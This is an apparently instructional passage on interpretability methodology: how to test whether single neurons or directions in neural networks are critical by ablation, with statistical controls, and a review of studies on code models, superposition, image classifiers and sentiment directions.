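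An experimenter can claim that every neuron in a sweep has a cost below the margin only if every neuron passes the test. This claim needs no correction for the number of tests, for the same reason as the bound for a clean sweep. If the claim is false, some neuron's true cost is at least the margin, and that neuron would pass by luck at most 5% of the time. But the claim does need more prompts, because even the neuron whose measured cost is raised most by noise has to pass. With a standard deviation of 0.05 nats, a true cost of zero and a margin of 0.01 nats, a single neuron has an even chance of passing with about 68 prompts. For a similar chance that all 6,144 neurons pass, the experimenter needs around 720.

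Even a successful equivalence test shows only that the average cost is small. A neuron that helps on half of the prompts and hurts on the other half can have an average cost of zero and still have a large effect on every prompt. Testing the average absolute change, or the KL divergence, would detect this.

### Controls in the OpenCoder experiments

Wilam's ablations of groups of neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code with 147,456 MLP neurons, illustrate several of these precautions. For each Python construct, such as the `for` loop, he found the 5% of neurons (7,373) that respond most to it compared with the same word in other roles, such as inside a comment. For 16 constructs, the prompts contain positions where the grammar largely determines the next token, such as the colon that must follow `for x in y`. He zeroed each construct's whole set of neurons and measured the loss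 at those positions.

Zeroing any 7,373 neurons is likely to do some damage, so the raw rise in loss would say little about these neurons in particular. Wilam therefore also zeroed random sets of the same size and subtracted their average cost. He did this at three points in the model's training:

| Tokens of training | Median excess loss (nats) | 95% interval | Constructs above the random average | Constructs above all 320 random sets |
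|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.19 billion | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.14 | 12 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| 84 billion | 0.25 | 0.03 to 0.66 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| 2.03 trillion | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 14 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

The median is sensible because the effects are very uneven. The excess loss for `try` was 5.95 nats, and a few values like that would dominate an average. For the overall claim, Wilam used a sign test, which counts how many constructs are above the random average and ignores the size of the effects. A fair coin tossed 16 times gives at least 12 heads 3.8% of the time and at least 14 heads 0.2% of the time.

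An earlier draft expressed the effects in units of the random sets' spread, as one might report a result as three standard deviations above chance. This didn't work because the spread kept growing as Wilam drew more sets, so it had no stable value to use as a unit. At the two later points in training, the costs of the random sets have a long tail, which Wilam attributes to a few sets that happened to include neurons the model relies on heavily. Suppose 99 random sets have a cost of 0.1 nats each and one has a cost of 5 nats. The standard deviation of all 100 is 0.49 nats, but a sample of 20 will probably miss the outlier and have a standard deviation of zero.

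He replaced it with ranks. A construct's own set would have a higher cost than all 320 random sets by chance 1 time in 321. That is just low enough to pass a correction for 16 constructs, which requires 1 in 320, and the 2, 8 and 8 constructs in the table meet that requirement.

Ranks can't serve the same purpose in a single-neuron sweep if the other neurons are the only comparison. One of the 6,144 neurons always ranks first, and the chance that it is a given neuron is 1 in 6,144, or about 0.00016. That is roughly 20 times the 0.000008 that the correction requires, so the experimenter has to use the variation between prompts instead.

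A sweep with a single-neuron threshold could also miss a group of neurons that clearly affects the behaviour. If the sets' final excess of 0.40 nats were spread evenly and additively over 7,373 neurons, each would account for about 0.00005 nats, far below a threshold of 0.01. Wilam didn't ablate the neurons one at a time, so their individual effects may be much less even. The size of the group's effect also depends on how one selects the neurons. A simpler way of standardising their activations picks out somewhat different sets and gives a final excess of 0.73 nats.

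A non-significant cost does not show that zeroing a neuron is harmless, as one result from the same data illustrates. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, found that the neurons that respond most to a construct keep changing throughout training, and only 14% of those chosen at 84 billion tokens were still in the set at the end. Zeroing the old sets at the end of training cost a median of 0.14 nats more than zeroing random ones (interval −0.01 to 0.42, p = 0.09). Wilam concludes that the old neurons have not kept their function. But the interval includes 0.40, the median effect of the current sets, and zeroing 4 of the 14 old sets cost more than zeroing any of the random sets. A direct comparison supports the weaker conclusion that zeroing the old sets does less damage than zeroing the current ones, by a median of 0.28 nats (interval 0.11 to 0.77).

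In the same work, Wilam handles another negative result more carefully. None of the 169 constructs he followed settled on a fixed set of neurons. To test whether his method would have detected settling, he inserted artificial settling points into the measured data and reran the analysis. The method detected sudden settling more than 99% of the time. It detected gradual settling equally well if it began by 500 billion tokens, but never if it began at a trillion or later. He could therefore say which kinds of settling the data exclude.

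An experimenter could do the same with a sweep by picking neurons at random, adding an artificial cost of 0.02 nats to their results, spread realistically over the prompts, and counting how often the analysis classifies them as critical. If it does so 38% of the time, finding no critical neurons in the sweep is only weak evidence against costs of that size.

### What to publish

If a sweep reports only how many neurons exceeded one threshold, readers cannot check any of this. Three more results would let them do so.

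Reporting the whole distribution of costs lets a reader apply a different threshold, or add up the small costs and compare the total with the cost of ablating all those neurons together. The distribution should include negative costs, and it is most useful when reported with each neuron's standard error and highest cost on any prompt or class of prompts.

The report should also give the largest average cost and its interval, since a claim that no neuron is critical depends most on the neuron with that cost. An estimate from the same prompts used to select the neuron will probably be too high, so it is better to measure the cost again on new prompts.

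The report should give the verdict at several thresholds. Suppose that in a sweep of a layer's 6,144 neurons, 2,300 have a cost above 0.001 nats, 14 have a cost above 0.01 and none has a cost above 0.1. Depending on the threshold, more than a third of the layer counts as critical, or only 14 neurons do, or none do. Wilam planned for this problem in his study of training. He set a threshold of 0.70 for the share of neurons that a settled set must keep, and repeated the analysis at every value from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01.

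A table of this information, with one row per neuron, would fit in a file of about 20 megabytes even for the nearly 459,000 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B.

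## Could one direction be critical when no neuron is?

A direction can be critical even when no single neuron is. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and later parts of the network depend on such combinations. If many neurons each carry a little of a signal, ablating one hardly changes the combination, but ablating the direction removes the signal. A single neuron is a direction with only one non-zero weight, so a sweep that ablates neurons one at a time tests only those directions and can't rule out that another is critical.

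### A signal spread over 1,000 neurons

Suppose that 1,000 neurons all have the same activation $t$, which varies from input to input, and that each adds $0.01t$ logits to the right answer's lead. When $t$ is 1, the lead is 10 logits. Zeroing one neuron lowers the lead by 0.1%, to 9.99 logits.

To ablate a direction, the experimenter describes it by a vector $v$ of length 1 and subtracts the part of the activations $h$ that lies along it:

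$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v .$$

Researchers call this projecting out the direction. If $v$ has a 1 for one neuron and zeros elsewhere, the formula sets that neuron to zero and changes nothing else, so single-neuron zero-ablation is a special case. In the example, $v$ has the entry $1/\sqrt{1000}$ for every neuron, and the formula subtracts the average activation of the 1,000 neurons from each of them. Every activation becomes zero, and so does the lead, because the mechanism uses only one direction in activation space even though it is spread over 1,000 neurons.

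Projecting out this direction is not the same as zeroing the whole layer, because differences between neurons survive. Two neurons with activations 3 and 1 have an average of 2, so they end up at 1 and −1. The first still exceeds the second by 2, and a later neuron that reads only the difference receives the same input as before. (A ReLU neuron never outputs −1, so the objection that zeroing creates unusual states applies here too.)

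A critical direction exists whenever the lead is a sum of the neurons' contributions, $w \cdot h$, with fixed weights $w$. Projecting out the direction of $w$ then brings the lead to zero on every input, however many neurons contribute. The "Nobel Peace" circuit with a hundred weak neurons is an example.

For one prompt and one token position, a critical direction is easy to find. If $v$ points along the layer's activation vector, projecting it out zeroes the entire layer at that position, so ablating $v$ breaks the behaviour whenever zeroing the layer does. A more useful claim is that one fixed direction matters on many inputs that weren't used to choose it.

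Some mechanisms have neither a critical neuron nor a critical direction. Suppose a score is the largest of four activations, which are 5, 5, 0 and 0 on half of the inputs and 0, 0, 5 and 5 on the rest. The behaviour breaks if the score falls below 2. Zeroing any one neuron leaves the score at 5. Projecting out any one direction leaves it at 2.5 or more on at least one kind of input, because a direction that removes more from one pair removes less from the other. Bringing the score to zero on all inputs requires projecting out two directions, one for each pair.

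### More features than neurons

Superposition is one reason to expect important directions that match no single neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the word for networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as being written in French. A layer of 1,000 neurons can have at most 1,000 directions at right angles to each other. If it stores 10,000 features as directions, some of them must overlap, and most can't have their own neuron.

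Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through a case with three features and two neurons. The three directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad w_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad w_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

If only feature 2 is present, with strength 1, the activations are $w_2$. Their dot product with $w_2$ is 1, and their dot product with either of the other directions is −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero. A later layer can therefore recover any feature exactly if that feature occurs alone. If all three are present with equal strength, they cancel and the activations are the same as when none is present, so superposition works only when few features occur together.

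Ablating either neuron in this layer weakens feature 2 without removing it. Zeroing the first neuron lowers the feature's reading to 0.75, and zeroing the second lowers it to 0.25. Projecting out $w_2$ removes feature 2 completely, but it also lowers the reading of feature 1 by a quarter when feature 1 is present, because the two directions overlap. This side effect can be much smaller in a large layer. For 10,000 features in 1,000 neurons, a bound from Shi and colleagues allows every overlap to be as low as about 0.03. If every overlap were that low, projecting out one feature would lower the reading of any other by only 0.09%.

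But features can also spread over several neurons without superposition. Shi and colleagues start with two features that have one neuron each, then rotate the feature directions by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and the layer has lost no information. Finding a critical direction but no critical neuron is therefore not evidence of superposition.

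However, a function like ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes different from other directions and encourages features to line up with them. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls such axes a privileged basis. In its small networks, some neurons responded to one feature and others to several, but the paper warns that it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

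### Ablating random directions in image classifiers

Zhou and colleagues tested whether neurons are special compared with other directions. They applied a random rotation to the units in a late layer of two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet18, which replaced the units with the same number of random combinations of them. They then set one rotated coordinate to zero and rotated back to the original coordinates, which is equivalent to projecting out one random direction. Without the zeroing step, the two rotations cancel and accuracy stays the same.

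In both networks, ablating units lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class clearly more than ablating random directions did. It also lowered overall accuracy more, but the gap was so small that Zhou and colleagues magnified the graph's scale a thousandfold to show it.

The difference is larger for single classes because a unit that responds to waterfalls matters mainly for a few classes, while a random direction contains a little of every unit, so ablating it slightly lowers accuracy on many classes. Suppose ablating a unit lowers accuracy by 36.5 points on one of 365 classes and has no effect on the others, while ablating a random direction lowers accuracy by 0.1 points on every class. Both lower overall accuracy by 0.1 points, but the largest drop on any class is 36.5 points for the unit and 0.1 points for the random direction.

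This is good evidence that units in these networks are not arbitrary directions, but it doesn't show that they are the most important ones. In the example with 1,000 neurons, ablating a random direction removes a thousandth of the lead on average, the same as ablating a neuron. The rotation test would show no difference between them and would not detect the direction that carries the whole signal.

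Training can also change how much a single unit matters. Zhou and colleagues trained another AlexNet with dropout applied to half of the units in the same layer at every step. The worst class drops were much smaller for all of these units, and fewer units matched a recognisable visual concept. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as class information scattering across the layer. But the spare copies that Morcos and colleagues suspected would also make the drops from ablating single units smaller, and the ablations alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

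### Neurons compared with learned features

If a model's features are directions, researchers can try to learn those directions from its activations by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Researchers often prefer these learned features to neurons because they assume that explaining a behaviour takes fewer features than neurons.

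*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* challenges that assumption. Its main task is subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, such as choosing "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". The prompts follow four sentence templates and come in pairs that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. For each template, the experimenters used 300 pairs to rank neurons by a gradient-based estimate of their effect, and 40 other pairs for testing.

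They took the highest-ranked neurons as a circuit and measured the right verb's lead in logits, $m$, in four conditions: with the model intact, with everything at its mean, with everything outside the circuit at its mean, and with only the circuit at its mean. Two scores summarise the result:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit only}} - m_{\text{all ablated}}}{m_{\text{intact}} - m_{\text{all ablated}}}, \qquad
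\text{completeness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit ablated}} - m_{\text{all ablated}}}{m_{\text{intact}} - m_{\text{all ablated}}} .$$

A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness, because it can perform the task alone, and 0 for completeness, because the rest of the model can't perform the task without it. If the lead is 4 logits in the intact model, 0 with everything ablated, and 3.8 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.95.

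About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two. With the best ranking method, this was about the same as the number of features needed from sparse autoencoders trained on the MLP blocks' outputs. Circuits made from the individual coordinates of those outputs, which have no privileged basis, had to be roughly 100 times larger than neuron circuits. Neurons kept this advantage in two Gemma-2 models, and also when the replacement value was zero in a version of the test without paired prompts.

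The completeness score is relevant to the argument from a negative sweep. Ablating the 200 neurons together removes nearly all of the verb's lead, so they form a breaking set, and a small one in a model with nearly 459,000 MLP neurons. But the comparison covers only two lists of components, so it doesn't test whether a single direction fitted to this task would do as well as either. That seems plausible, since the model only has to track whether the subject is singular or plural.

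Scaling a single neuron's activation is sometimes enough to change the model's answer. In a second task, the model answered 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The experimenters multiplied the activation of one neuron in layer 23 by factors from 0 to 2, and on most questions some factor in this range changed the top answer from the capital to the state. The neuron appears to push the model towards naming a capital, so the answer probably changes at or near a factor of 0, which is zero-ablation. That would make the neuron critical for those questions.

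### Sixty-four neurons against one direction

Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, make a different case for neurons, which is that a single direction misses how they interact. Their neurons are the individual numbers that attention heads output, not MLP neurons, and they add to activations instead of zeroing them. The aim is to make a model perform a task, such as translating a word into French, when the prompt contains no instructions or examples. The method has four steps:

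1. Run the model on prompts with ten worked examples and on prompts with none, and record the average difference in each neuron's activation.
2. Use gradients to estimate how much adding this difference would raise the right answer's logit, and keep the neurons with the highest estimates.
3. Adjust which neurons to change and by how much, for up to 50 rounds, recalculating the gradients with the current changes in place.
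4. Add the final amounts to the activations at the last token of new prompts.

The third step is included because the effects are not linear. Among the 16 neurons with the highest first estimates for French translation in Llama 3.2 3B, some lowered the right answer's logit when changed alone, and the best strengths within a pair were unequal. Multiplication inside the network is one cause. If a later part of the network computes $ab$, and $a$ and $b$ are both 1, adding 1 to either raises the product by 1, but adding 1 to both raises it by 3.

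Ernst and colleagues compared their method with function vectors, an existing technique that averages the outputs of selected attention heads and adds the resulting direction at one layer. They used 12 tasks, six of them with the answer already in the prompt, such as picking the fruit from a list of words. Average accuracy was:

| Intervention | Llama 3.2 3B, answer not in prompt | Llama 3.2 3B, answer in prompt | Qwen3 8B, answer not in prompt | Qwen3 8B, answer in prompt |
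|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 28% | 4% | 3% |
| One direction, at its best layer | 57% | 63% | 33% | 43% |
| 64 neurons, without step 3 | 66% | 73% | 53% | 65% |
| 64 neurons, all steps | 89% | 98% | 87% | 98% |

These 64 neurons are less than 0.1% of those considered. But the table doesn't show that directions are inadequate, because the function vector is an average, whereas Ernst and colleagues fitted the 64 strengths to each task. They also found that 64 or more neurons worked well when all of them were in the same layer, and adding fixed amounts to a fixed set of neurons in one layer is the same as adding one direction. On a benchmark of open-ended writing, their method performed about as well as recent dense methods.

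The experiment also tests only sufficiency, not whether the model needs those neurons, or that direction, when it performs the task normally.

### Testing whether a direction is critical

Testing whether a direction is necessary requires projecting it out of the model's activations. Researchers have done this repeatedly for sentiment, the positive or negative tone of a text. According to *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), ablating one direction removed 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. Ablating it only at commas removed 36%, so a large part of the signal was at tokens that have no sentiment of their own.

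Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, found, without using sentiment labels, the direction along which a model's average activations for nine sets of emotional texts differ most. Projecting it out at every layer lowered accuracy on film reviews from 87.6% to 50.5% (chance) in Qwen3-8B, but only from 88.0% to 82.5% in Llama-3-8B. By most thresholds, the direction is critical in the first model and not in the second. Projecting out random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points on average, but only three were tested per model.

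A random direction may also be too weak a control. Activations usually vary much more along some directions than others, so projecting out one direction can change them much more than projecting out another. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in two small Qwen2.5 models. They removed up to seven emotion directions together at one layer, scaling the removal on each text so that it changed the activations about as much as removing seven random directions.

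On tweets, disturbing the emotion directions then lowered scores by only 2.39 and 1.10 points more than disturbing the random ones. On film reviews, the differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, neither significant after Holm's correction. Yet a simple classifier using only the emotion directions correctly labeled about 89% and 91% of the tweets, so a property's being readable from a direction is poor evidence that the model depends on that direction. Because of the scaling, Khan and colleagues tested whether disturbing these directions matters more than disturbing others by the same amount. Testing whether the model can do without them would require removing them completely.

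After a negative sweep, the experimenter may claim that no single neuron in the swept set was critical, for this behaviour and on these inputs. That does not extend to directions, even within the same layer. A claim that one direction is critical needs a separate experiment:

1. Choose the direction using half of the inputs, for example by subtracting the average activations on prompts with one answer from those on prompts with another.
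2. Project it out on the other half and apply the same measure and threshold as in the sweep. To compare it with the neurons of one layer, do this in that layer's hidden activations. For a direction in the residual stream, do it at every layer, because later layers can write the removed component back, as *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) points out.
3. Repeat with random directions, including some matched for the size of the change, and measure an unrelated task to check for general damage.
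4. Swap the two halves and see whether they give similar directions. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* the two had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.

If the behaviour breaks in step 2 but not under the controls, the experimenter can report a critical direction but no critical neuron. If the behaviour survives, the experimenter has ruled out only that direction. A layer has infinitely many directions, so they can't all be tested one by one as neurons can. The experimenter can use gradients to search for the most damaging direction, but the search may stop before finding it.
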